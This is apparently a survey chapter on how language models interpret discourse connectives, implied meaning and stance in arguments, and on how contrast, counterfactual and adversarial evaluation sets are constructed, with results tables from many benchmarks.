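Words such as "but", "although" and "because" relate one statement to another, and in a debate they often determine which side a sentence supports. Pietroń and colleagues attribute the 6,876 contrast errors they counted to models relying on the first clause and ignoring the one after "but". The counts don't show whether models do this, so the claim needs direct tests of how models handle links between clauses.

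### How a connective picks out the point

Because "but" usually introduces the speaker's point and "although" the concession, moving "although" can reverse the stance and leave everything else in place.

| Sentence | Stance on the ban | Stance from the first clause alone | Stance from the last clause alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ban would be a nuisance, but the air would be cleaner. | For | Against | For |
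| The air would be cleaner, but the ban would be a nuisance. | Against | For | Against |
| Although the ban would be a nuisance, the air would be cleaner. | For | Against | For |
| The ban would be a nuisance, although the air would be cleaner. | Against | Against | For |

The last two sentences have the same clauses in the same order and differ only in where "although" appears. A model that used only the first clause would get one of the four sentences right, while one that used only the last clause would get three right, including both sentences with "but". A model can therefore do well on sentences with "but" without using the connective.

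"Because" introduces a reason, so moving it to another clause can also change a sentence's stance. "Because shops are closing, the city wants to ban cars" presents the ban as a response to the closures. "Shops are closing because the city wants to ban cars" makes the plan the cause of the closures, which is an argument against the plan.

Often no connective links two sentences, as in "The next town banned cars. Half its shops closed." Most readers would infer that the ban drove customers away and take this as an argument against a ban. They have to supply the unstated "so" or "as a result" from general knowledge about shops, and they may be wrong, because the shops could have closed for another reason.

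### Naming the link

The most direct test is to show a model two passages and ask how they are related. *BeDiscovER* (Li and Carenini, 2025) included this test in a larger benchmark of discourse tasks, using 8,757 items from 38 datasets in 16 languages. The model was given both passages and their context, and chose one of 17 labels, such as contrast, concession, causal or explanation. The datasets follow six frameworks, each with its own rules for annotating these relations.

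GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025 that reasons before it answers, had the best average. Li and Carenini ran it with low and high reasoning effort and compared it with DeDisCo, a system trained on annotated examples from these datasets.

| Framework | GPT-5-mini, low effort | GPT-5-mini, high effort | DeDisCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency structure | 46.1% | 51.2% | 77.2% |
| eRST | 33.9% | 36.0% | 71.8% |
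| ISO | 47.3% | 56.8% | 72.0% |
| Penn Discourse TreeBank | 42.9% | 47.4% | 79.0% |
| RST | 42.3% | 46.6% | 64.9% |
| SDRT | 34.2% | 37.9% | 83.0% |
| Unweighted mean | 41.1% | 46.0% | 74.7% |

Even with high effort, GPT-5-mini was almost 29 points behind DeDisCo on average. Unclear reference labels don't seem to be the main reason for the gap. On GENTLE, a collection of English texts annotated under eRST, annotators agreed closely (kappa above 0.9), but GPT-5-mini got only 25.1% right. On UMUC, another English dataset, kappa was 0.31 and the model got 56.6% right. These kappas are for the datasets' original labels, before conversion to the common set of 17 relations, so they are only a rough guide to how well people would do.

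Li and Carenini suggest that models do badly on eRST because the framework is new and the models have seen little of it. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5-mini scored 50.8% on GUM, a larger English corpus annotated under the same framework. The GENTLE texts aren't unusually hard in themselves, since the model scored 47.7% on them when the labels followed the rules of the Penn Discourse TreeBank.

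Knowing the annotators' conventions probably explains part of the gap, as it did for coreference. The prompt listed the 17 labels without defining them. Another of Li and Carenini's tasks shows how much this can matter. Models had to choose among four functions of "otherwise", on which annotators agree well (kappa 0.87). In one example, a reviewer praises a camera's close-up mode and continues "otherwise, I thought the specifications somewhat limited". The first clause is an exception to the general verdict in the second.

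GPT-5-mini scored 35.5% at high effort when the prompt gave only the names of the four functions. It scored 43.9% with definitions and 71.8% with definitions and examples. A model could beat the first two scores by always giving the same answer. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, apparently did this when it answered without reasoning, since its accuracy of 44.6% and its F1 exactly match those of a constant answer. Much of GPT-5-mini's difficulty with the first prompt was that the prompt didn't explain the labels, but someone who saw only those results might have concluded that the model can't interpret "otherwise".

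However, definitions alone do not solve the problem for the 17 relations. Bu and colleagues included a one-line definition of each relation in their own test, which has 500 items in each of 12 languages. GPT-5 got 45.8% of the English items right, close to the 47.1% that GPT-5-mini scored on Li and Carenini's English items without definitions. Worked examples lowered GPT-5's score over all languages from 48.0% to 38.4%.

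GPT-5 most often confused two labels that both fit "because", labelling 222 causal relations as explanations. "Kim fell because Mary pushed her" gives a cause, while "This hat will fit because I've had the same one before" gives a reason to believe the hat will fit. Mixing these up would rarely change the stance of an argument. But if the 222 cases come from all 12 languages, as seems likely, they are only about 7% of the errors.

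Neither test measures whether a model can tell which clause carries the point, which is what matters most in a sentence with "but". Li and Carenini state the direction of the relation in their prompt, and Bu and colleagues instruct the model to ignore it. A model could correctly label all four sentences about the car ban as concessions without knowing which clause the speaker concedes. Conversely, most people can tell what "but" does in these sentences without having learned the difference between a contrast and a concession.

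### Using a link without naming it

Models do better when they only have to use the links. In another of Li and Carenini's tasks, the model has to put the scrambled sentences of a text back in their original order. GPT-5-mini placed all five sentences correctly in 75.7% of 883 short stories, compared with less than 1% for random guessing and 89.1% for the best trained system.

Some of the model's orders that were marked wrong may also be reasonable. In one story, Tom lends a friend his phone, the friend drains the battery, Tom gets the phone back much later, and it dies shortly after. The story would make equal sense if the phone died before Tom got it back. On the other hand, the stories have been public since 2016, so models may have seen some of them in training.

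A task based on chats from an online board game tests whether models can find links between messages and name the relation each link expresses. GPT-5-mini's F1 was 66.0% for finding the links, but 38.8% when it also had to name the relations. The best trained system's F1 fell less, from 77.5% to 60.7%. People also found naming harder, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.72 on the links and 0.58 on the relations. A low score for naming relations is therefore weak evidence that a model misses the links.

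### With and without a connective

If models depend heavily on connectives, they should do worse where no connective marks the link. The clearest sign of this in Li and Carenini's results is the gap between Thai and Nigerian Pidgin, which each have about 8,000 training examples. Most relations in the Thai corpus have an explicit connective, while the Nigerian Pidgin corpus has fewer connectives. GPT-5-mini got 64.9% of the Thai items right and 36.9% of the Nigerian Pidgin ones. DeDisCo scored 97.1% and 59.9%, and all the other models in the comparison also did better on Thai.

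Li and Carenini's explanation, the presence of connectives, is plausible. But the two corpora also differ in language and in the kinds of text and relation they contain. To isolate the effect of connectives, a researcher would have to compare the same sentences with and without the connective, keeping only those where people still infer the same relation without it.

Bu and colleagues test each situation with a separate task. In the first, the model copies a sentence and puts brackets around any connectives. In the second, it sees two passages with no connective between them and supplies the word that fits best, or answers that none fits. With worked examples, GPT-5 scored 47.2% on the first task in English and 24.4% on the second, while GPT-4o mini scored 52.7% and 24.4%.

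These scores don't show that unmarked links are twice as hard to understand, because the two tasks require different things. When a model has to supply a missing word, several words often fit, such as "so" and "therefore". People also scored lowest on this task, though they still beat the models, and Bu and colleagues call it partly subjective. In the first task, a model that understands "but" perfectly can still fail to bracket it, or can bracket a word that the annotators didn't count.

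### What changes inside a model

Another way to study connectives is to change one and trace the effect inside the model. In *Discursive Circuits*, Miao and Kan (2025) gave a model the opening "Bob is hungry", followed by either "so" or "but". The model had to choose between two endings, "he goes to the canteen" and "the canteen is closed". The first ending fits "so" and the second fits "but".

They built 27,754 such pairs from annotated texts. GPT-4o mini wrote the endings for the changed connectives, and one of the researchers checked 40 of them and found them all valid. They studied GPT-2 medium, a model from 2019. After fine-tuning on some of the pairs, it chose the correct ending about 80% of the time. A model that ignored the connective would choose the same ending both times and be right half the time.

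To find the parts of the model that respond to the connective, Miao and Kan ran it on the "but" version and replaced the signals in some of its internal connections with those from the "so" version. If this moves the model's choice back towards "he goes to the canteen", those connections help carry the effect of the connective. The researchers measured how much of the effect they had restored:

faithfulness = preference for the "so" ending after the replacement / preference for it in the normal "so" run

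The model's preference is the difference between the scores it gives the two endings. Replacing about 200 connections, or 0.2% of the total, restored about 90% of the effect, while replacing 200 random connections did almost nothing. Replacing the connections that earlier research found help GPT-2 predict a name restored only about half, so the effect isn't just general word prediction.

Miao and Kan repeated this for 13 relations, including concession, contrast and reason. Any two relations shared between 80 and 120 of their 200 most important connections. GPT-2 therefore seems to use many of the same internal connections to handle different connectives.

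The experiment is good evidence that changing a connective can change a model's choice through a small, identifiable set of connections, but weaker evidence that the model understands the connective, because the data may contain a shortcut. The original endings come from real texts, while GPT-4o mini's endings tend to be plainer. "However" is the original connective for only one of the 13 relations, but it replaces the original connective in at least six others. A model could therefore often succeed by choosing the plainer ending after "however".

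The task also differs from argument classification because the clause after "but" is the model's answer, so the model never has to weigh two clauses it has already read. A model could therefore choose the right ending every time and still give too much weight to the first clause when classifying whether a speaker supports a ban.

### Arguments and longer reasoning

Four of the 46 tasks that Ajjour and colleagues collected come closer to this kind of weighing. They ask whether one statement in an argument attacks or supports another, a relation that connectives often signal. These four belong to a group of 16 argument mining tasks. Across the group, GPT-4.1 had an average macro F1 of 59.7% with four worked examples, and Llama 3.3 70B reached 52.7%.

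These averages are a poor measure of how well models recognise attack and support, because they also include very different tasks. In four of those tasks, the model has to mark exactly where each argument begins and ends, and a span that is off by one word counts as wrong. GPT-4.1 scored only 21.2% on one of these four.

Whether longer reasoning helps depends on the model and the task. The table compares low with high reasoning effort for GPT-5-mini, and a plain prompt with one that also tells the model to think step by step for GPT-4.1.

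| Test | Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming relations, mean of six frameworks | GPT-5-mini | 41.1% | 46.0% |
| Function of "otherwise", with examples | GPT-5-mini | 51.9% | 71.8% |
| Putting short stories in order | GPT-5-mini | 68.3% | 75.7% |
| Finding and naming links in game chats | GPT-5-mini | 32.1% | 38.8% |
| Argument mining | GPT-4.1 | 53.6% | 54.2% |
| Argument reasoning | GPT-4.1 | 55.6% | 46.5% |

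GPT-5-mini improved on all four tests, most clearly on "otherwise", where it could compare each sentence with the definitions and examples. It improved less at naming relations, although it wrote roughly seven times as much reasoning on many of the datasets. When Qwen3-32B reasoned first, its score rose from 32.9% to 41.1% on GUM but fell from 34.5% to 28.4% on a Czech dataset.

GPT-4.1's nine-point drop on argument reasoning is weak evidence that thinking about links between clauses hurts performance, because the tasks in that group mostly involve spotting fallacies, personal attacks and standard patterns of argument. When Ajjour and colleagues examined the errors models made while reasoning step by step, they found that the models often had trouble with emotional language or failed to follow the instructions.

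### Do models neglect the clause after "but"?

None of these tests measures how much weight a model gives to each clause, so they neither support nor refute the claim that models rely on the first clause and give too little weight to the one after "but". Models are clearly worse than trained systems at naming relations, and they probably handle unmarked links less well than marked ones. But a model could have both weaknesses and still interpret "but" correctly, since "but" is a marked link and interpreting it doesn't require naming the relation.

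Many sets like the four sentences about the car ban, each on a different topic, could test the claim. A model that relies on the first clause would label about a quarter of the sentences correctly, mainly those with "although" in the middle. A model that relies on the last clause would label three quarters correctly and fail on exactly the sentences with "although" in the middle. A model that uses neither clause order nor the connective would give all four sentences in a set the same label, and so get half of them right.

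## How well do models infer what is meant but not said?

People can oppose a car ban without saying so. In a debate, most readers would take "Some shops survived the ban" as a complaint that others closed, although the sentence only says that some stayed open. A model that takes such a sentence at face value will answer "no argument", an error that Pietroń and colleagues attribute to literal reading. To find out whether models tend to read literally, researchers need tests in which a wrong answer shows how the model interpreted the sentence.

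### Four ways to imply a stance

| | Sentence | Literal content | Implied point | Stance on the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicature | Some shops survived the ban. | At least one shop is still open. | Others closed. | Against |
| Presupposition | The council hasn't explained why the ban failed. | There is no explanation yet. | The ban failed. | Against |
| Irony | Terrible news: children can cross the street again. | It is bad that they can. | The ban did some good. | For |
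| Rhetorical question | Since when do bicycles hold up ambulances? | A request for a date. | They never do. | For |

An implicature is something a listener infers by assuming that the speaker is being cooperative. For example, "some shops survived" suggests that not all did, because the speaker could just as easily have said "all" if every shop had survived. The inference is stronger if the speaker knows what became of every shop. One task in *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) tests for this effect.

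A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted, and it remains even when the sentence is denied. "The council has explained why the ban failed" and "The council has not explained why the ban failed" both presuppose that the ban failed. An ironic speaker means the opposite of the literal words, and readers notice the irony here because hardly anyone minds children crossing the street safely.

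Often only the situation shows that a question is rhetorical, meaning that the speaker is making a claim rather than asking for information. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) tested this by keeping a question fixed and changing who asks it and when. When a stern father asks his daughter "Have you done your homework?" in the middle of a game, he is ordering her to stop playing. When a panicked student asks her classmates the same question, she is admitting that she hasn't done hers.

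For each situation, twelve models chose among five readings of the question. On 400 hard items, OpenAI's o3 did best with 67%, while people averaged 88%. Two design choices probably widen this gap. Arai and Ren kept only items on which at least four of five annotators agreed, so the human average could hardly fall below 80%. They also picked some of the hard items because models and annotators agreed less on them.

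Many of the wrong answers were non-literal interpretations. In one item, an older sibling asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose an insulting interpretation, "You clearly can't handle that by yourself."

### Wrong answers that show the misreading

Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, built a test that includes items whose wrong options each represent a kind of misreading. In one item, Lenny asks his date Bianka where she lives, and she answers "I live on the moon." The right option is that she doesn't want him to know her address. "Bianka is an alien" is a literal reading. "Bianka is not educated" is a wrong inference, which goes beyond the literal words but misses her meaning. The option that she wants to make Lenny angry is merely associated with the scene.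 Some items also have an irrelevant option, such as that a runner needs a new computer.

The test has 943 items in English and 943 in Mandarin Chinese. In each language, 165 are short texts that researchers wrote for testing, 718 are brief exchanges with an implied yes or no, and 60 are longer dialogues from a television comedy, *The Big Bang Theory* in English and *My Own Swordsman* in Chinese. The eight models tested range from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The table gives their average accuracy on the items with labelled wrong options, then the share of errors from each misreading.

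| Items | Accuracy | Literal | Wrong inference | Association | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, short texts | 73.5% | 78.9% | 7.3% | 6.7% | 7.2% |
| English, dialogues | 49.6% | 52.4% | 8.2% | 26.5% | 13.0% |
| Chinese, short texts | 68.8% | 66.0% | 11.3% | 11.5% | 11.2% |
| Chinese, dialogues | 47.8% | 47.0% | 13.6% | 21.0% | 18.3% |

These shares suggest that models read dialogues less literally than short texts, but the short texts cover six kinds of task and the dialogues only three: completing a joke, recognising irony, and working out why a speaker breaks a rule of conversation, as Bianka does. The shares also depend on the total number of errors. For a fairer comparison, the next table covers only the three tasks found in both settings and gives each kind of answer as a share of all answers.

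| Answer | Models, English short texts | Models, English dialogues | People, English dialogues | Models, Chinese short texts | Models, Chinese dialogues | People, Chinese dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65.1% | 49.6% | 76.7% | 60.8% | 47.8% | 82.5% |
| Literal | 24.5% | 25.8% | 8.7% | 22.1% | 23.8% | 2.3% |
| Wrong inference | 1.5% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 2.2% |
| Association | 4.1% | 13.3% | 5.8% | 7.5% | 11.1% | 3.7% |
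| Irrelevant | 4.8% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 8.2% | 10.3% | 9.3% |

The models chose the literal option about equally often in short texts and dialogues, so more literal reading doesn't explain why dialogues are harder for them. Their English accuracy fell by about 15 points from short texts to dialogues, and an increase in association errors accounts for nine of those points. In Chinese, wrong inferences increased the most.

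Comparison with people, however, gives good evidence that the models were more literal on average. On the English dialogues, models chose the literal option three times as often as people did, which accounts for 17 of the 27 points between them. On the Chinese dialogues, they chose it ten times as often.

On the English irony items, associations rose from 2% of the models' answers for the short texts to 19% for the dialogues. This rise is harder to interpret because the wrong options for the dialogues may be more tempting. Cao and colleagues wrote most of them, while those for the short texts come from an older test. People who got these dialogues wrong also chose an association slightly more often than the literal reading.

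Averages over the eight models also hide how well the best one did. Gemini 3.5 Flash got 86.7% of the English dialogues and 90.0% of the Chinese ones right, more than the human participants did in either language. The human scores come from ten students per language, who were told to go with their first interpretation. Gemini may also have seen the scripts in training. Cao and colleagues changed the characters' names and shortened the scenes, but the right answer in the joke items is still the original punchline.

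Two of the weaker models had similar accuracy on the English dialogues but made different kinds of errors, a difference that accuracy alone doesn't capture. Llama 3 8B scored 35.0% and Llama 3.2 3B scored 32.8%. Irrelevant options made up 6% of the 8B model's errors and 19% of the 3B model's, while the 8B model chose the literal reading more often.

Changing the prompt altered the mix of errors only slightly. Asking the models to first work out what the speaker thought or wanted raised their accuracy on the English dialogues from 49.6% to 52.9% and slightly reduced the share of errors that were literal interpretations. General step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy to 48.3% and slightly increased that share.

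In argument classification, a model may answer "no argument" because it reads the text literally or because it applies a strict definition of an argument. In *PILAPS*, a literal answer at least shows which reading the model chose, though not why.

### Asking what else the speaker could have said

The inference from "some" to "not all" depends on what the speaker could have said instead. In *PRAGREST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to make this kind of comparison, which they call counterfactual reasoning. A listener reasons that if the speaker had meant one thing, the speaker would probably have used other words, and so probably meant something else.

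The training needed no human labels. Qwen3-14B, for example, wrote 6,000 short situations, each with a question and an answer, and the researchers kept the 3,000 that the model rated most highly. The researchers then told it to answer those questions by comparing the speaker's words with likely alternatives. They trained it on the answers that passed an automatic check, but left out the instructions so that it would learn to reason this way without them. Finally, the model answered each question several times, and the researchers rewarded it for answers that passed the check.

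A second version of the model went through the same stages with a general instruction to think about the speaker's meaning.

| Test | Before training | Trained with the general instruction | Trained to compare alternatives | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PragMega (jokes, irony, hints and so on) | 81.7% | 84.6% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| LUDWIG (indirect yes-or-no answers) | 82.7% | 84.3% | 86.5% | 86.2% |
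| MetoQA ("blue jacket" for a sailor and so on) | 71.8% | 76.2% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

On average, the model gained 5.5 points when it learned to compare alternatives and 3.0 points with the general instruction, so more than half of the gain doesn't depend on the comparison. On PragMega, the two trained versions appear to differ by only two items out of 169. The larger difference on MetoQA is better evidence that the comparison helps.

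Park and colleagues then looked at which errors on PragMega had disappeared. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the wrong answers into five types, and an answer could belong to more than one. Errors from missing the speaker's intention fell from 40 to 22, literal readings from 30 to 15, and misread jokes or figures of speech from 8 to 4. Inferences that the text doesn't support and wrong judgements about whether two events are connected did not decrease. Both Qwen models made about a quarter fewer errors overall on this test, so accuracy alone would not show that literal readings had halved.

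Three people sorted 40 of the errors as a check. Their average agreement (kappa) was 0.63 with each other and 0.61 with GPT-4.1-mini, much higher than the 0.09 that Beesetty first found for mathematical errors. But two of the three were on the project team.

The before-and-after comparison has a more serious problem. GPT-4.1-mini, the judge, saw the written reasoning as well as the answer, and training changes how the model writes its reasoning. If a trained model discusses several possible meanings and then picks the literal one, the judge may no longer classify the error as a literal reading. PragMega, the older test from which Cao and colleagues took their short texts, already has labels for its wrong options. Counting how often the model chose a literal option before and after training would show whether it made fewer literal readings, without needing a judge.

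The two types of error that remained matter for argument classification. On the abortion sentences, GPT-5.2 seems to have erred mostly by classifying neutral sentences as arguments. That is closer to inferring too much than to reading too literally, so training of this kind might not help.

### Judging what others say, and saying it

A model that classifies arguments only has to interpret other people's words. In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Sieker and Zarrieß (2026) compared how well 14 models judge language with how well they produce it. Their example is the question "How old is the current king of France?" A good answer points out that France has no king, and recognising such an answer may be easier than thinking of it.

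Sieker and Zarrieß tested models on German questions about politics that contain a false claim. GPT-4o rejected the claim in 38% of its answers on one set of questions. When it judged whether an answer accepted the claim, rejected it or left the matter unclear, it agreed with human annotators 63% of the time. Sieker and Zarrieß take such gaps as a sign that models perform better as listeners than as speakers.

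The two percentages are hard to compare, though, because a speaker is right only if it rejects the claim, while a judge is right whenever it matches the human label. If GPT-4o was judging its own answers, 62% of them had not rejected the claim. A judge that always answered "accepted" could then have scored up to 62%, depending on how many answers were unclear. On another set of questions, GPT-4o did slightly better as a speaker, scoring 84% compared with 78% as a judge.

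On one task, the strongest models showed the opposite pattern and completed sentences more accurately than they judged them. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the more fitting of two words to complete a German sentence, as in "the sun" rather than "a sun", but scored 86% and 82% when they judged completed sentences. On a task about logical conclusions, GPT-5 was perfect in both roles, while Claude's accuracy as a judge was 5%. The scoring program could read only about 5% of Claude's judgements, so this figure reflects the format of its answers.

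Many of the smaller models were clearly better at judging completed sentences than at choosing the word to complete them. Qwen3-14B judged 98% of the completed sentences correctly but, given two words to choose from, picked the right one only 42% of the time. A good classification score is therefore weak evidence that a model will use the same distinction in its own writing.

### Implied arguments in online comments

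*LLMs for Argument Mining* (Guida, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing implied meaning in argument classification. Models read an online comment and an argument it uses, such as "It is discriminatory to refuse gay couples the right to marry", and decided whether the comment supports or attacks that argument. GPT-4o had an F1 of 95% and Gemini 1.5 Flash 94%. When the models also had to decide whether the support or attack was explicit or implicit, their scores fell to 58% and 57%.

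The scores dropped because the models had trouble deciding how openly the writer had expressed a stance, not because they missed what the comments implied. A model has to recover the implied stance to classify an implicit attack as an attack, and the scores of about 95% show that these models usually did. A model that always got the stance right but guessed between "explicit" and "implicit" would score about 50% if the classes were equally large, so these models did little better than guessing on that distinction.

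The distinction between implicit and explicit attacks is also unclear. One comment says that same-sex marriage is immoral and against nature, and that marriage is between a man and a woman. The annotators labeled this an implicit attack on the argument about discrimination, presumably because it never mentions discrimination, but Gemini labeled it explicit. Guida and colleagues suggest that aggressive language misled the model, but the comment rejects same-sex marriage so openly that some readers would agree with Gemini. The annotators agreed only moderately with one another.

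Guida and colleagues also tested whether models can tell if a comment uses a given argument at all. About two thirds of Gemini's errors were false alarms, often on emotional or sarcastic comments, and the researchers conclude that it detects too many arguments. But this share, too, depends on how many opportunities there were for each kind of error. Always giving the more common answer yields a macro F1 of 44%, which implies that this answer is right for about 79% of the comment-argument pairs. If it is "not used", as seems likely, the proportion of used arguments that Gemini missed was almost twice the proportion of unused arguments that it wrongly detected.

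Some of the false alarms may be reasonable inferences. One comment calls Barack Obama "another Hitler", and Gemini labeled it as using the argument that he is not fit to lead. The annotators disagreed, but most people who compare a president to Hitler mean that he shouldn't be president.

### Health videos and posts about mental health

In applied work, too, breaking down the scores can reveal weaker performance on some features. *Structured Claim-Level Discourse Representations for Dense Health Narratives* (Nilizadeh, Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues, 2026) splits 60 short health videos into 1,191 claims. Gemini 2.5 Flash got the stance right for 91.6% of the claims about the weight-loss drug Ozempic, but averaged only 72.7% on six further features that the researchers call pragmatic, such as how certain the speaker sounds.

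| Feature | Claim alone | With added rules | With rules and step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical relation | 55.9% | 84.2% | 80.3% |
| Type of claim | 82.8% | 86.4% | 82.1% |
| Evidence | 79.6% | 84.2% | 61.7% |
| Certainty | 93.9% | 90.3% | 91.0% |
| Time | 71.3% | 91.4% | 74.2% |
| Purpose | 52.7% | 82.1% | 49.5% |
| Mean | 72.7% | 86.4% | 73.1% |

The scores behind the 72.7% average span more than 40 points. Gemini almost always recognised how certain a speaker was, but correctly classified the purpose of a claim only about half the time. From this breakdown alone, a reader might conclude that Gemini can't tell an explanation from a story or an advertisement.

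The added rules make this unlikely. Nilizadeh and colleagues took the rules from meetings where the annotators had settled their disagreements, and Gemini's score for purpose rose by 29 points when the prompt included them. That prompt also included the neighbouring claims, but adding those claims alone had slightly lowered the average. Much of the original weakness therefore came from not knowing the annotators' conventions, as it did when GPT-5-mini classified uses of "otherwise". The gain may be smaller on new material, since the rules came from work on the same dataset.

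With the rules, Gemini matched the reference labels about as well as the two annotators had matched each other (kappa was 0.76 in both cases), although the human figure covers all four health topics. The features also have little to do with implied meaning. A model can miss the irony in a remark about a drug and still correctly classify it as a statement about the present.

The breakdown by class matters more in *PRIME* (Oram, Padole and colleagues, 2025), where models read posts about mental health and labelled statements about the writer "definitely true", "definitely false" or "might be true". Qwen2.5-7B had an accuracy of 62%, but its F1 was 95% for "definitely false" and only 8% for "definitely true". It must therefore have labelled nearly all of the definitely true statements "might be true".

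With three worked examples in the prompt, the model's F1 for "definitely true" rose to 67% and its accuracy to 75%, close to people's 78%. Before it saw the examples, the model had apparently distinguished "definitely" from "might" differently from the annotators. People also found this distinction hard, and their F1 for "might be true" was 53%, lower than the model's 60% without examples. A cautious reader could defend the model's first answers, because a post can imply that its writer is depressed without making it certain.

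## How are contrast, counterfactual and adversarial test sets built?

Contrast sets and counterfactually revised data both test whether a model's answers change as they should after small edits to a text. Experts make the edits for contrast sets, and crowd workers make them for the best-known revised data. Adversarial test sets consist of items that people chose or wrote because some model got them wrong.

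### Edits by experts

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed that dataset builders also edit some of their test items by hand. One of their examples asks whether pupils should wear uniforms and gives the argument that uniforms emphasise the social divisions they are meant to remove. The correct label is "against". The edited version keeps the argument but asks whether schools should ban uniforms, which changes the correct label to "for".

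Gardner and colleagues define a decision boundary as the division of all possible inputs by their correct labels. The local decision boundary around an item x is the part of that division close to x:

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

Here x′ is a nearby input, y′ is its correct label, d measures the distance between two inputs, and ε is the largest distance allowed. A contrast set is a sample of these nearby inputs, usually chosen so that y′ differs from the label of x. A model is consistent on the set if it labels every member correctly. Experts judge which edits are small enough because there is no agreed formula for the distance between two sentences.

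The experts list the phenomena that the dataset is supposed to test, then draw items from the test set and edit each one for a phenomenon on the list. They should not look at a model's answers while editing, because the items would then be biased towards that model's particular weaknesses. Most edits took one to three minutes, so editing 1,000 items would take about 17 to 50 hours.

Gardner and colleagues edited test items from ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. Every model scored 4.6 to 25.7 points lower on the edited items than on the originals. On four datasets, some of the researchers also answered items that others had edited.

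| Dataset | Model, original | Model, edited | Model, whole set right | People, original | People, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSPECTRUM (stance of arguments) | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% | 91.5% | 90.3% |
| IMDb (sentiment of film reviews) | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Quoref (resolving references) | 70.5% | 55.4% | 29.9% | 95.2% | 88.4% |
| ROPES (applying a text to a new case) | 47.7% | 32.5% | 17.6% | 76.0% | 73.0% |

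Scores dropped least on identifying the stance of arguments, the task closest to argument classification. The percentages are consistent with 196 correct answers on the 217 original items and 186 on the edited ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People also scored almost seven points lower on the edited Quoref questions, so those questions may simply have been harder.

Gardner and colleagues stress that a contrast set can reveal a failure but can't rule one out, because it covers only a few of the possible edits.

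### Edits by crowd workers

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews. Each rewritten review had to fit its new label and remain coherent, without unnecessary changes. The researchers read every rewrite and rejected about 2%. They also had workers revise sentence pairs for natural language inference. Other workers checked the new labels, and the researchers discarded about 9% of this data.

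The revised texts were intended for training as well as testing. A simple classifier trained on ordinary reviews learned to treat "romantic" as a sign of a good review and "horror" as a sign of a bad one. Editors leave such words in place when they reverse a review's sentiment, so in the original and revised reviews together, the words appear under both labels and are no longer useful cues.

A linear classifier trained on 1,700 original reviews got 80% of the original test reviews right but only 51% of the revised ones, about the same as guessing. BERT's accuracy fell much less, from 87.4% to 82.2%. In the inference task, BERT trained on 500,000 original pairs had an accuracy of 90.4% on original test pairs but 54.3% on pairs whose premise workers had revised.

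Gardner and colleagues had experts edit the same film reviews and trained BERT in the same way. BERT lost 9.6 points on the experts' edits, compared with 4.9 points on the crowd workers' edits after training on 19,000 reviews. So the experts' edits seem to have been harder for BERT, though people found them no harder than the original reviews.

### Items that models get wrong

There are two common ways to build an adversarial test set. Writers can try out items on a model that answers each one immediately, and keep going until it gets one wrong. The inference test ANLI was built this way. Researchers can also start with a large dataset and remove the items that are easy for a model.

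*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies a filtering method called AFLite. AFLite turns each item into a list of numbers taken from a partly trained language model, called the adversary. It then trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the training data and uses them to predict the labels of the test items. It removes the items that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats the process until it finds few more to remove.

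Most edits in a contrast set change the correct label, and the edits are chosen without regard to whether a model fails on them. Researchers usually use the term "adversarial examples" for small changes that make a model change its answer even though the correct label should stay the same.

### Newer models on these tests

By 2023, newer models had closed some of the gaps. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) reported that the best model scored 82.9% on revised inference pairs, compared with 64.3% for BERT. On the last and hardest round of ANLI, the best model scored only 49.6%. They also tested Flan-T5-11B on Gardner's sets. It did better than the 2020 models on several of them, but the share of sets it got entirely right stayed low except on film reviews. Asking it to reason step by step didn't raise that share on any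 dataset.

More recent results are often close to perfect when a set tests one clear distinction. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o scored 97% on a test of pronouns in translation, where a system from 2018 had scored 72%. For *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026), Yadav and Bhardwaj wrote 163 pairs of sentences in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Many of the pairs contrast a slur used against a woman with a sentence that condemns the same slur. The best simple classifier got both sentences right in 71% of the pairs, and a frontier language model did so in every pair. But that model had helped to write the test, and the sentences come from only 40 templates, so they call its score an optimistic ceiling.

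*Humanity's First Exam* kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The best five models tested later still answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. These scores are little evidence about discourse reasoning, because only 12 of the 544 prompts test implied meaning.

Accuracy can also stay level while individual answers change. In *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), edits to logic questions had little effect on most models' accuracy, but Gemini 2.5 Flash changed some of its answers on the harder questions. The researchers reused the original question wherever an edit was unavailable, which by itself limits how much accuracy can change.

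The 2025 and 2026 tests use different items from Gardner's, so they can't show how much of the old gap remains. But their results make it unlikely that the best current models usually ignore small changes in meaning.

### One argument about uniforms, edited four ways

Suppose the thesis is that schools should require uniforms. The table shows an invented argument and four edits of it.

| Version | Text | Correct label |
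|---|---|---|
| Original | Our school switched from casual clothes to uniforms. It cost parents a lot of money, but it made the pupils happy. | For |
| New referent | Our school switched from uniforms to casual clothes. It cost parents a lot of money, but it made the pupils happy. | Against |
| New contrast marker | Our school switched from casual clothes to uniforms. It cost parents a lot of money, although it made the pupils happy. | Against |
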